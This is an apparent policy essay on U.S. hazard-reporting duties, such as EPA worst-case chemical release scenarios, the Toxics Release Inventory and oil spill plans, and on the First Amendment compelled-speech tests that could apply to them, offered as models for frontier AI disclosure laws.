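# Hazard and Worst-Case Reporting Duties in Regulated Industries as Models for Frontier AI

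## The reporting duties and the free speech rules that could apply to them

A hazard report is a statement about a danger or a harm that a law makes a company prepare, file or publish. American law has required such reports from regulated industries for decades. A chemical plant that holds enough chlorine must estimate how far the gas could spread after a worst-case release, count the people who live within that distance, and report the number to the federal government. Hardly anyone calls this compelled speech, meaning speech that the law requires of someone who would rather stay silent or say something else, even though the plant would presumably prefer not to report the number. But companies have challenged several newer reporting laws as compelled speech. Drug makers sued over Oregon's price reports, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western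 states, blocked a law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content (Sokhansanj and Arnold, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, 2026). This contrast matters more now that California and New York have passed laws requiring safety disclosures from developers of the most powerful AI models.

Four older reporting duties serve as comparisons. Under the Clean Air Act, plants that hold large quantities of listed chemicals file accident plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and each plan includes a worst-case scenario, an estimate of the greatest harm the plant could cause under stated assumptions. Factories tell the EPA each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, and the agency publishes the figures in a database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Drug manufacturers report harmful reactions to their medicines to the Food and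 Drug Administration. Employers log workplace injuries and illnesses under Occupational Safety and Health Administration rules, and many must send the records to the agency.

Companies have seldom challenged any of the four duties as compelled speech, but that does not establish that the duties are constitutional. American courts decide constitutional questions only when someone with a stake in the answer brings a case. A duty that nobody has challenged on free speech grounds might be plainly lawful, or it might be vulnerable but cost companies too little to justify a lawsuit.

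### The right not to speak

The Supreme Court has long read the First Amendment's protection of free speech to include a right not to speak. In 1943 it held that West Virginia could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. In 1974 it struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticized, and in 1977 it held that New Hampshire could not make drivers display the state motto on their license plates.

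Companies have this right too. The main case is *Pacific Gas and Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986). The utility mailed a newsletter with its monthly bills to more than three million customers, and the newsletter included political editorials as well as recipes and energy-saving tips. California's utilities commission reasoned that the leftover space in the envelope belonged to the customers, so it let a consumer group that opposed the company in rate proceedings use that space four times a year. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the company by five votes to three. Justice Powell, writing for four of the five, reasoned that for a corporation, as for a person, the decision to speak includes "the choice of what not to say".

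That gives a company standing to object to a hazard report, but only a weak argument against it. The commission had forced the utility to carry an opponent's opinions, whereas a hazard report contains the company's own information about its own operations. Powell made a similar distinction in a footnote. He separated the envelope order from rules that make a utility mail out legal notices, such as notices of upcoming hearings, and wrote that states have "substantial leeway" in deciding what information businesses must disclose. This helps regulators but isn't decisive, because it is a footnote in an opinion that only four justices joined.

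### Three levels of review

Whether an objection succeeds depends largely on how hard the court looks at the law, and there are three main settings.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that dictate the content of speech, and a law requiring a particular statement does so almost by definition. The government must prove that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests". The Court repeated that formula in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a 2026 decision about a licensed counselor, and added that regulations rarely pass (excerpted in Barnett and Blackman, 2026). The envelope order in *Pacific Gas and Electric* failed this test because California could have helped the consumer group by awarding it costs and fees, without involving the company's mail.

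Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, roughly the speech that accompanies buying and selling, which had no First Amendment protection before 1976. The test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), and *Compelled Commercial Speech* (Post, 2015) sets out its four steps. A court first asks whether the speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. If it fails either condition, it gets no protection. Otherwise, the government must show that it has a substantial interest, that its rule directly serves that interest, and that the rule reaches no further than necessary. In *Central Hudson*, New York had banned utility advertising that promoted the use of electricity. Saving energy was a substantial interest, but the state lost at the last step because the ban also covered advertising for efficient appliances. Post complains that the Court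 has given only vague and inconsistent guidance on the last three steps, which leaves judges considerable discretion.

The most lenient test takes its name from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised in newspapers for clients injured by a contraceptive device. Ohio required lawyers who advertised contingent fees (a share of any award) to state that clients who lost might still owe costs. The Court upheld the requirement. Under Zauderer review, a required commercial disclosure stands if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably relates to a proper government interest, and is not "unjustified or unduly burdensome". The justices reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly for the information it gives consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding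 a particular fact.

Judges disagree about which disclosures Zauderer covers. The holding refers to preventing the deception of consumers, and some judges treat this as a limit and apply a stricter test to disclosures required for any other purpose. Post calls that a misreading and argues, fairly persuasively, that if an advertiser's interest in hiding a fact is minimal, it stays minimal whatever the state's reason for requiring disclosure. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the narrow reading as a minority position. Courts have applied Zauderer's lenient test to cigarette warnings, country-of-origin labels on meat, and the explanations that companies must give securities regulators for buying back their own shares.

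The requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" is harder to meet. In *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit treated intermediate scrutiny as the rule for compelled commercial speech and Zauderer review as an exception. The court refused to apply the exception to a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, and the warning failed intermediate scrutiny. This precedent is worrying for anyone who drafts a hazard report, since regulators often want reports on dangers that experts still dispute.

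A report also raises a question that a label does not, which is whether it counts as commercial speech at all. The Supreme Court has described commercial speech as speech proposing a commercial transaction, and an accident plan on file at the EPA doesn't propose one. If a court took the definition literally, the plan would fall outside commercial speech and face strict scrutiny, so a table of chemical quantities would get more protection than an advertisement. Courts have not always applied the definition literally. Post points to a 2014 case about reports that manufacturers had to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission on minerals from central African war zones. Every party to the case treated those reports as commercial speech, although they were not advertisements. How far the category extends beyond selling remains unsettled, and much of the legal risk for any new report depends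 on the answer.

If a court sees a law as regulating conduct, with only an incidental effect on speech, it may skip heightened review and ask only whether the law is a rational way to address the problem. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning to uphold a rule requiring doctors to tell patients certain facts before an abortion, because obtaining informed consent is part of practicing medicine. One could likewise argue that keeping an injury log is part of running a workplace. But *Assessing Commercial Disclosure*, a Congressional Research Service report, cautions that the line between speech and conduct is hard to draw and that the Court has not often upheld laws on this basis.

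A long tradition of similar regulation can also justify an exception. But the state has to prove that the tradition exists, and in *Chiles* the U.S. Supreme Court found that Colorado had not done so. Federal reporting duties from the later twentieth century may not be old enough to qualify.

### What *NIFLA* said about familiar warnings

The U.S. Supreme Court commented most directly on ordinary warnings in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called *NIFLA*. California required notices from pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell patients about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. Unlicensed centers had to state on their premises and in all their advertising that they had no medical license. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement around those words,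 in as many as 13 languages.

By five votes to four, the Court held that both notices were probably unconstitutional. Zauderer review did not cover the licensed clinics' notice, because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial topic. The unlicensed centers' notice failed even under Zauderer, because California had not shown that the notice would cure a harm that was "potentially real not purely hypothetical", and the burden on the centers would have been too heavy even if it had.

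Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, then added that the Court did not question the legality of "health and safety warnings long considered permissible", or of "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". Any government lawyer defending a hazard report would quote this passage, and it makes it seem unlikely that courts will suddenly strike down the older duties.

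Still, it does not settle how reports would be treated. A warning or product disclosure is usually a short statement for customers, while a hazard report may run to many pages, often goes to an agency first, and may describe a plant or workplace that no customer sees. The majority also did not explain how old a warning must be to count as "long considered permissible", or who must have considered it so. If nobody has challenged a duty, its defenders may have decades of compliance to cite but no judicial decision.

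In dissent, Justice Breyer objected more broadly that virtually every disclosure law requires someone to deliver a particular message. Taken literally, he wrote, the majority's starting point could therefore put much of securities and consumer protection law at risk. He thought the majority's reassurance was "more likely to invite litigation" than to prevent it, because the majority gave later courts no reasoned way to tell lawful disclosures from unlawful ones. The reassurance was also unnecessary to the result, so it does not bind lower courts as a holding would, though they will give it weight.

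### Four distinctions among reports

Hazard reports differ from one another in four ways that bear on these tests.

**Fact and opinion.** Zauderer review depends on the difference between a fact, such as how many workers broke a bone last year, and an opinion or judgment, such as whether the employer's precautions were adequate. That difference counts for much less outside commercial speech, as the U.S. Supreme Court made clear in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what percentage of the previous year's collections had reached the charities. The Court struck the rule down even though it required only a number, holding that compelled facts burden protected speech just as compelled opinions do. It gave the example of a law requiring anyone who speaks in favor of a government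 project to begin with the average cost overruns of similar projects. North Carolina argued that its rule concerned only the fundraiser's profit and so should get the more lenient review given to commercial speech. The Court answered that a charitable appeal mixes money and advocacy too thoroughly for judges to apply different tests to different phrases.

Filing means giving information to a government body, whether or not the public later sees it. Publication means making information public, whether the company or the government does it. A remark in *Riley* gives some support to having companies file and the government publish, as they do under the Toxics Release Inventory. While listing less burdensome alternatives, the Court observed that the state "may itself publish" the financial forms that it makes fundraisers file. Donors would then get the information without fundraisers having to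 interrupt their appeals with unwelcome figures. But the Court offered this only "as a general rule" and was not deciding a challenge to the filing requirement. The forms also held financial data, which is quite different from a company's assessment of its own dangers.

A filing requirement can violate the First Amendment even when the government promises to keep the contents private. California required charities to give the state the names of donors. According to Public Citizen's *Americans for Prosperity v. Rodriquez; Thomas More Law Center v. Rodriquez*, the Ninth Circuit had declined to strike down the requirement on its face, partly because nonpublic disclosure places little burden on the freedom to associate. The Supreme Court reversed in 2021 and struck down the rule on its face. *Supreme Court Reaffirms First Amendment Protection For Associational Privacy*, a newsletter from the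 law firm Wiley, reports that the government had to prove that the burden was narrowly tailored to a "sufficiently important" interest. The decision probably threatens few hazard reports, because it concerned freedom of association and a list of donors to a political cause is far more sensitive than a list of chemical leaks. But it does rule out the argument that a filing raises no First Amendment question because the public never reads it.

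**Past event and forecast.** An injury log records past events, while a worst-case scenario describes an accident that has not happened and probably never will. None of the three tests mentions this difference, but it affects whether a disclosure counts as "factual", because an inspector can check last year's injuries against medical records and nobody can check a forecast that way in advance. A company might also cite *NIFLA*'s phrase about "purely hypothetical" harm against a worst-case scenario, but that argument looks weak. The Court was asking whether the disclosure addressed a real problem, and a tank of chlorine beside a town is a real problem even if the accident in the report is imaginary.

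**Prescribed parameters and the company's own judgment.** Prescribed parameters are assumptions and values that the regulator fixes, such as the weather on the day of a hypothetical accident. Two engineers who apply the same rule to the same tank should therefore reach nearly the same number. Where the law leaves the assumptions open, the company must decide for itself what could go wrong and how badly, and its report looks more like opinion. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, and to avoid making businesses adopt the government's framing of contested issues. These two pieces of advice can conflict for forecasts, because fixed parameters replace the company's judgment with the regulator's. A company that considers the prescribed accident absurd could object to reporting a number it does not believe. That objection is much weaker if the report clearly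 attributes the assumptions to the regulator, because the company then vouches only for the inputs it supplied and the arithmetic.

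## Chemical accident plans and their worst-case release scenarios

The EPA prescribes nearly all the parameters of the worst-case scenario in a chemical accident plan, including the assumed weather. The company supplies a few facts about its tank and the surrounding area.

Congress ordered chemical accident plans in 1990, when it added section 112(r) to the Clean Air Act. Six years earlier, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The EPA adopted the main regulations for its Risk Management Program in 1996 (40 CFR Part 68). The program covers any plant that holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical in one process, for example 10,000 pounds of propane or 2,500 pounds of chlorine. EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999), a guide for chemical distributors, puts the list at 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances. More than 11,000 facilities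 fall under the program, according to The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters*. These include refineries and chemical works, but paper mills and food processors can qualify too.

### What a plant files

The EPA assigns each process at a plant to one of three levels. Program 1 has the lightest duties. For a process to qualify, the company must show that its worst-case release would not affect any "public receptor", which means a home, school, park or other place where members of the public might be. The process must also have gone five years without an accident that seriously harmed anyone or anything off the site. Program 3, the strictest level, covers processes in certain industries and any process already under the federal workplace safety standard for dangerous chemicals, and the EPA based Program 3's requirements on that standard,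 as Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026) explains. Program 2 covers all other processes.

A company's own worst-case estimate helps determine how heavily the EPA regulates it. This gives the company a reason to want a low estimate, which is one reason the EPA leaves so little of the calculation to the company.

A plant submits its plan to the EPA at least every five years. Much of the plan is data fields for registration details, the accident scenarios, the accident history, and descriptions of how the plant prevents accidents and would respond to one. The company has some room to write in its own words in the executive summary. A plant doesn't have to report a worst case for every tank. EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed and documented* explains that each Program 1 process needs its own scenario. For Programs 2 and 3, one scenario can represent all the toxic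 chemicals and another all the flammable ones, unless an accident elsewhere on the site could reach different members of the public.

The five-year accident history covers releases that killed or injured people, did significant damage, or forced neighbors to evacuate or stay indoors. For each release, the company gives the date, the chemical, the quantity and the event that started it. *Offsite Consequence Analysis Requirements & Modeling* (Hall and Johnson, 2020), a set of California training slides, also lists changes the plant made to its operations among the items to report, and specifies only two significant digits for numerical estimates.

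These histories let the EPA count accidents across the country. Reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026). The EPA now cites the drop as evidence that the program worked well enough before the agency tightened it in 2024. The reports give supporters and opponents of the stricter rules the same trend to argue from, but they can't settle whether those rules were needed, because they don't show how many of the remaining accidents the rules would have prevented.

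### Calculating the worst case

Two sections of the regulations govern the calculation. Section 68.25 defines the accident, and section 68.22 fixes the conditions in which it happens.

The company starts with the largest quantity that any single vessel or pipe holds. It can apply its own written limits, such as a procedure that keeps an ammonia tank no more than 85 percent full. It does not have to add the contents of connected tanks. EPA concedes that a company may be able to imagine a larger release, but does not require the company to model it as the worst case. The term is therefore slightly misleading, because a plant could in principle have a worse accident than the one it models.

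The worst case is the release that reaches the greatest distance beyond the plant's boundary, and it does not always come from the biggest tank. According to EPA's *Worst-case release from smaller process with larger distance to endpoint*, a smaller quantity may reach further if the plant keeps it at a higher temperature or pressure, or closer to the boundary.

The company next models the release, assuming that a toxic gas escapes completely over ten minutes, so the release rate per minute is the quantity divided by ten. A toxic liquid spills all at once and spreads into a pool one centimeter deep, unless a dike confines it, and the company calculates how fast the pool evaporates. A flammable gas forms a cloud and explodes. The company can count passive safeguards that would survive the accident, such as dikes and buildings, but not active ones, such as automatic shutoff valves, water sprays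 and scrubbers, however good they are. It also can't consider how likely the accident is, and it doesn't need to identify anything that could cause the tank to fail. These exclusions remove most of what a company and a regulator would otherwise argue about.

The default weather is a wind of 1.5 meters per second (3.4 miles per hour) and very stable air, as on a calm, clear night, when a gas cloud thins out slowly. A company that runs its own model may use milder conditions only if three years of local data show that the weather at the site was never that bad.

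The cloud then drifts until it thins to an endpoint, which for a toxic gas is a concentration that the EPA sets for each substance, such as 0.0087 milligrams per liter of air for chlorine. Below the endpoint, nearly everyone should be able to breathe the air for an hour without serious lasting harm or becoming too ill to escape. In one of EPA's examples, 20,000 pounds of sulfur dioxide escape at a rural site, and the cloud travels 11 miles before it reaches the endpoint. At an urban site it travels 4.5 miles, because buildings and trees stir the air. The company decides whether its site is rural or urban, using a definition under which a forest can count as urban. In this example, the circle for a rural site has about six times the area of the circle for an urban one.

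Finally, the company draws a circle around the tank with that distance as its radius, estimates from census data how many people live inside, and notes whether the circle contains places such as schools, hospitals and parks. Since the wind blows a toxic cloud in one direction, no single release would reach everyone in the circle. The New Lede gives an estimate that 177 million Americans, more than half the population, live in the "vulnerability zones" of high-risk facilities. That total includes everyone whom some accident could reach under bad conditions, so a forecast of casualties would be far lower.

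Even with so many fixed assumptions, two competent engineers can get different answers, because companies may use models other than the EPA's. EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999) compares the agency's method with two computer models under the same assumptions. For 10,000 pounds of ethylene oxide at a rural site, the EPA's tables give a distance of 3.6 miles, and the two models give 2.2 and 2.7. For a spill of 20,000 pounds of acrylonitrile at an urban site, the tables give 2.9 miles, and the models give 1.3 and 1.0. The agency describes its tables as rough estimates and warns that distances beyond six to ten miles are "very uncertain".

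Companies that use the same prescribed parameters can still get different results unless the regulator also prescribes the model. But letting companies choose the model probably helps the EPA legally. A company that thinks the agency's method exaggerates the danger can use another one, as long as it keeps the required assumptions, so the agency is not forcing it to file a number from a model it rejects.

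### A propane tank, worked through

The explosion calculation is simple enough to do by hand. EPA converts the flammable gas into an equivalent amount of TNT and then finds how far the blast would carry:

$$D = 17 \times \left(0.1 \times W \times \frac{HC_f}{HC_{TNT}}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here *D* is the distance in meters at which the blast raises air pressure by 1 pound per square inch (psi), and *W* is the weight of the gas in kilograms. *HC<sub>f</sub>* is the energy that a kilogram of the gas releases when it burns, 46,333 kilojoules for propane. *HC<sub>TNT</sub>* is the energy that a kilogram of TNT releases when it explodes, 4,680 kilojoules. The endpoint is 1 psi because a blast of that strength can shatter windows and partly demolish houses.

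Suppose the largest tank at a plant holds 10,000 kilograms of propane, or about 22,000 pounds. The factor of 0.1 means that a tenth of it, 1,000 kilograms, takes part in the explosion. Propane releases 9.9 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, so this equals about 9,900 kilograms of TNT. The cube root of 9,900 is roughly 21.5, and multiplying by 17 gives 365 meters, a little under a quarter of a mile. (The EPA's own worked example uses 50,000 pounds and gets 0.3 miles.)

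| Input | Value in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Propane | The company |
| Most that one tank holds | 10,000 kg | The company |
| Location of the tank | The center of the circle | The company |
| Share of the gas that explodes | 10 percent | The EPA |
| Blast pressure at the endpoint | 1 psi | The EPA |
| Constant for damage at 1 psi | 17 | The EPA's method |
| Energy of propane and of TNT | 46,333 and 4,680 kJ/kg | Physical data in the EPA's guidance |
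| Residents within 365 meters | Depends on the site | Census data |

An inspector could check everything the company contributes by visiting the site and reading the tank's paperwork. The EPA makes the more debatable choices, and they have large effects. According to the engineering handbook the agency relied on, the explosive share in most major vapor cloud explosions has been between 1 and 10 percent, and the EPA chose the top of that range. At 1 percent, the distance would be about 170 meters instead of 365, and the circle would cover roughly a fifth of the area. The agency also says that explosions of this kind are unlikely. A propane company could reasonably complain that 365 meters overstates the danger, though the EPA presumably intends the estimate to be high.

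The company can still change the result by changing the plant. If it replaced the tank with two that each held 5,000 kilograms, the distance would fall to 290 meters. The process could then qualify for Program 1 if the nearest house stood 300 meters away and the process had a clean accident record. This incentive is good on the whole, since smaller tanks usually mean smaller accidents, but the single-vessel rule ignores the possibility that one exploding tank would set off the other.

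### The scenario that the company chooses

Plants in Programs 2 and 3 must also report alternative scenarios, at least one for each toxic chemical and one for the flammable chemicals as a group. The EPA gives companies far more discretion over these scenarios than over the worst case. The accident must be more likely than the worst case, and it must have effects beyond the fence unless no such accident is plausible. The company can assume typical local weather and account for its active safeguards. For a flammable substance, it can describe a fire instead of an explosion.

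EPA suggests accidents such as a split hose, a failed weld, an overfilled tank or a punctured shipping container. The company has to consider its accident history and its own safety reviews, and it can reuse a real event from its past. It does not have to calculate probabilities or justify its choice to the agency. In its guidance, EPA advises choosing a scenario that the company could explain to emergency responders and the public.

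Worst-case and alternative scenarios can give very different distances. Sulfur dioxide travels 11 miles in the worst case but only 0.6 miles in the agency's alternative example for a rural site, where the gas escapes at 160 pounds a minute instead of 2,000. Weather accounts for much of the difference, since the smaller leak would reach about 2.8 miles in worst-case weather.

The alternative scenario is more open to a free speech challenge than the worst case, because it requires a forecast that depends on the company's own judgment. However, the company has so much freedom in choosing the scenario that it can hardly claim the government is dictating its speech. That freedom also makes alternative scenarios hard to compare, since one plant may describe an accident that really worries its engineers while its neighbor describes a leaking hose. Worst cases are easier to compare across plants,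 but they are poor predictions, and alternative scenarios are generally better ones.

### From open plans to reading rooms

The 1996 regulations provided for public access to the plans, and the EPA intended to put them on the internet. The FBI and other security agencies objected that a searchable national collection of worst-case scenarios would help an attacker find the tanks that endangered the most people. In August 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which limited public access to the accident scenarios in each plan.

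The Act blocked ordinary freedom of information requests for the scenarios and told the executive branch to assess the risks and benefits of publication. The assessments came out in April 2000. The Justice Department concluded that putting the scenarios online would increase the risk of an attack. The EPA concluded that publicity would probably lead to fewer accidents, because companies would have more reason to reduce the danger if their neighbors knew about it. Both conclusions were probably right, which makes it difficult to decide whether to publish the scenarios.

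The government settled on reading rooms where, under rules from August 2000, a person who shows photo identification can read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month and take notes but not make copies. In January 2026, the menu of EPA's *RMP Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* still listed the reading rooms. It also listed an online service where people can check whether an address may lie within a plant's danger zone, without seeing the scenario.

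These limits apply to officials, and companies remain free to publish their own scenarios. The Act briefly required something similar. Plants had 180 days to hold a public meeting and summarize their scenarios for neighbors, although small businesses could post a written summary instead. Companies had to explain their scenarios in their own words much more than they do when filing a form.

The Act also exempted propane and other flammable fuels from the program if a site burns them itself or sells them at retail. The tank in the example above would therefore be covered only if the plant used the propane for something else, such as making other chemicals.

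Public access has since shifted with each change of administration. According to the EPA, a 2017 rule added disclosure requirements, most of which never took effect, a 2019 rule rescinded or modified some of the 2017 measures, and a 2024 rule restored many of them. From May 2027, the 2024 rule is due to require plants to give chemical hazard information, on request, to people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles. The EPA also put a map of the plants online in its RMP Public Data Tool, then took the tool down in 2025.

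In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed another reversal. Plants would no longer have to answer requests from the public. The EPA would instead share a fixed list of information through the data tool, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). The tool would have no map or accident scenarios, and users could search only by county or facility name. The government's regulatory agenda, which the Office of Management and Budget publishes, estimates that the whole proposal, including changes to audits and safety reviews, would save companies at least $234 million a year.

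*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), an August alert from the law firm Spencer Fane, reported that the comment period had closed and that a final rule was likely later in the year. The EPA had apparently not issued one by early October, so the 2024 rule still stands.

The agency says it is restricting information for security reasons, as the FBI did in the 1990s. That argument is strongest for the worst-case scenarios. An attacker can find many chemical tanks from a road or a satellite photograph, but would need something like the worst-case figures to rank them by potential harm. The argument seems weaker for the information that neighbors could request under the 2024 rule, such as the names of the chemicals and the plant's accident record. Neighbors have obvious uses for that information, and it would be less useful to an attacker choosing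 a target.

### Oil spill plans and the walruses in the Gulf

Congress imposed a related duty on the oil industry in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Operators of tankers, offshore facilities and large storage sites must file plans for responding to a worst-case discharge in bad weather, defined as the loss of a ship's entire cargo or the largest foreseeable discharge from a facility. The word "foreseeable" leaves more room for judgment than the EPA's worst-case scenario, which is based on a single tank.

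BP had such a plan for the Gulf of Mexico, with federal approval, when its Macondo well blew out in April 2010. The presidential commission that investigated the spill found that the plan listed sea lions, sea otters and walruses among the local wildlife. None of them live in the Gulf. BP had copied the material from government websites. The plan also named a wildlife expert who had died several years earlier. It set out three worst-case scenarios, ranging from about 28,000 to 250,000 barrels, and used identical wording to analyze the shoreline effects of all three.

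BP's highest worst-case figure was a daily rate well above the roughly 60,000 barrels a day that escaped at first. The plan failed instead in the sections that required someone to think about what such a spill would do and how the company would respond, and the regulator approved those sections anyway.

This is strong evidence that a hazard report can satisfy the law and still be nearly worthless. The chemical scenarios are less vulnerable to this problem because anyone at the EPA can rerun the propane calculation in a few minutes. But a chemical plan also describes the company's prevention and emergency programs, and those descriptions could be just as worthless if nobody reads them critically.

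In 2024 the EPA extended the model by requiring worst-case discharge plans from certain facilities that store large quantities of hazardous substances within half a mile of navigable water. National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026) reports that an October 2026 rule moved the deadline for filing these plans from June 2027 to June 2030.

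### The program in court

Both sides have sued over the Risk Management Program. When the EPA delayed the 2017 rule by twenty months, environmental groups and several states sued, and in August 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the delay in *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA*. The court held that the Clean Air Act allowed the agency to pause a rule for only three months while reconsidering it, and that the EPA had not justified the delay in any case.

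Industry groups and some states then challenged the 2024 rule in court. The lead case, *Oklahoma v. EPA*, dates from May 2024, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. Industry groups also asked EPA to reconsider the rule. EPA refused in December 2024, but three months later, under a new administration, it announced that it would. If EPA repeals the disputed provisions, the court may never rule on them.

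The 2018 decision rested on administrative law and did not involve compelled speech. Someone may still have made a First Amendment argument against the program, since companies often raise more objections than a court discusses. Only a search of the briefs, going back to the 1990s, could rule that out.

The program has also given companies few good occasions to raise the argument. Since 1999, worst-case scenarios have mainly been filings that a small number of people read in supervised rooms. The duty to answer neighbors' requests would be a better test, because companies would have to give the information to the public themselves, but that duty has not taken effect and may never do so.

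## The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory covers releases that happen every year in ordinary operation, such as solvent that evaporates from a paint line or acid that a plant pours down a drain. This distinguishes it from an accident plan, which describes a release that will probably never happen. By law, anyone can look up the inventory's figures.

### From Bhopal to a public database

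In December 1984, a storage tank leaked at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal. *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know* (Wolf, 1996) puts the toll at more than 2,500 dead and over 200,000 injured. Nine months later, the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, released another chemical, and more than 150 people needed medical attention. Plant officials had not alerted the local authorities because they didn't expect the gas to leave the plant grounds. In 1985, the EPA determined that more than 6,900 toxic releases had occurred in the United States over five years, killing 135 people.

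Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. Much of the act deals with accidents. Local committees write emergency plans, and companies must tell them which dangerous chemicals they store and notify them immediately of a serious spill. Section 313, which created the inventory, is less closely related to Bhopal, since a yearly total of routine emissions would not have helped anyone on the night of the leak. Congress was also responding to a lack of information about how much toxic waste factories produced, and to a grassroots movement that had already won right-to-know laws in many states and towns.

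Industry and the Reagan administration's EPA opposed the right-to-know provisions. The EPA estimated that they would cost the average business between $400 and $10,000 a year, a modest amount for a large company. Companies worried more about how the public would react. Wolf quotes an IBM executive who thought the data would "scare a lot of people" and a corporate attorney who foresaw "panic in the streets". An environmental official at Johnson Wax expected public alarm to lead to stricter regulation.

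### Who reports, and what

Section 313 (*Toxic chemical release forms* in the U.S. Code) originally covered manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees. A plant files a form for each listed chemical that it makes, processes or uses above a threshold quantity. The EPA later lowered the thresholds for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things (Dudley, 2004, *It is Time to Reevaluate the Toxic Release Inventory*).

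| Chemical and activity | Yearly threshold |
|---|---|
| Most listed chemicals, manufactured or processed | 25,000 pounds |
| Most listed chemicals, otherwise used | 10,000 pounds |
| Lead and many persistent chemicals | 100 pounds |
| Highly persistent and highly accumulating chemicals | 10 pounds |
| Dioxins and similar compounds | 0.1 grams |

These thresholds measure how much of a chemical passes through a plant, not how much escapes, so a plant that captures nearly all its solvent may have to report while a smaller, leakier one does not. Reporting duties also depend on a facility's size and industry. According to *Emergency Planning and Community Right to Know* (Abell, 1994), dry cleaners, landfills and power utilities were exempt in the early 1990s, as was any manufacturer with nine employees, however much it released. The EPA has since added mining, electric power and other sectors.

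The form identifies the plant and its main business. It gives a range for the largest amount of the chemical on site during the year, and lists the waste treatment methods and their estimated efficiency. The central item is the separate amounts of the chemical that entered air, water and land. A senior official must certify that the report is accurate and complete. In 1990 Congress added items on recycling and on what the plant had done to produce less waste.

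The company doesn't have to measure anything new. It can use monitoring data it already collects under other laws, and where it has none readily available, the statute permits "reasonable estimates of the amounts involved". Suppose a furniture factory uses 12,000 pounds of a listed solvent in a year, and a contractor takes away 2,000 pounds of it as waste. If none of the solvent stays in the furniture or goes down the drain, the other 10,000 pounds must have evaporated, and the factory can report that figure as its estimate of releases to the air.

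Releases from most plants are harder to estimate, because a chemical may react, leak from hundreds of valves or end up in the product. Abell reports that the activist group Citizen Action found that 69 percent of the inventory data came from the least accurate estimation methods. The errors don't always benefit the company. One set of standard calculations for the chemical industry led most plants to overstate their leaks by a factor of five to ten.

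The inventory is thus less exact than it looks. Unlike in a worst-case scenario, the company often chooses how to estimate. It must still report something that really happened, so its figure can be wrong even if nobody can easily prove it. The 1990 additions allow estimates based on "best engineering judgment", according to the text reproduced on Counsel Stack, a legal website. A court would probably still call the resulting quantity a fact, but a report can depend heavily on professional judgment even when the company doesn't have to give its opinion on whether its plant is safe.

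### A narrow exception for trade secrets

A company can withhold only one thing as a trade secret, the specific identity of the chemical. It must still report the quantities and name the general class to which the chemical belongs. The U.S. Code (2017) sets out four things that the company has to show:

- It has kept the identity confidential and taken reasonable steps to protect it.
- No other federal or state law requires it to make the identity public.
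- Disclosure would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position.
- A competitor could not readily discover the identity by reverse engineering.

The company also has to give the EPA the real name and explain its claim. Anyone can petition the agency to release the name, and a frivolous claim carries a $25,000 penalty. A doctor or nurse who needs the name to treat a patient can get it regardless.

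According to Wolf, only 28 of more than 19,000 reporting facilities claimed a trade secret in the first year. One commentator had warned that the trade secret rules could "ruin many businesses", and an EPA spokesperson had predicted heavy litigation. The narrowness of the exception may have discouraged some claims, but the low number suggests that most companies had little to hide from competitors in a list of waste chemicals. A requirement to report recipes or production methods would presumably have met more resistance.

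### Publicity without a limit on emissions

Section 313 requires the EPA to put the reports into a national computer database and make that database accessible to anyone. A company only has to file its reports with the EPA and the state. It doesn't have to put the figures on its products, mail them to neighbors or mention them in advertising.

Section 313 does not limit what a plant may release. Other laws may, but under this one a factory can release a million pounds of a listed chemical if it reports the amount correctly. The penalties apply to faulty or missing reports and run up to $25,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. Even so, the EPA estimated in the early 1990s that over 30 percent of covered facilities had failed to file. Abell notes that many manufacturers did not know the law existed.

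Any effect on pollution has to come from people who read the figures, including the company's own managers. After its first report, Monsanto's plant in Pensacola, Florida, cut its reported emissions by 74 percent by 1991 while increasing production. Among other changes, it neutralized acid differently, which reduced a waste stream of ammonium nitrate by 18 million pounds. Managers can learn from reporting how much material they are throwing away, and some reductions pay for themselves.

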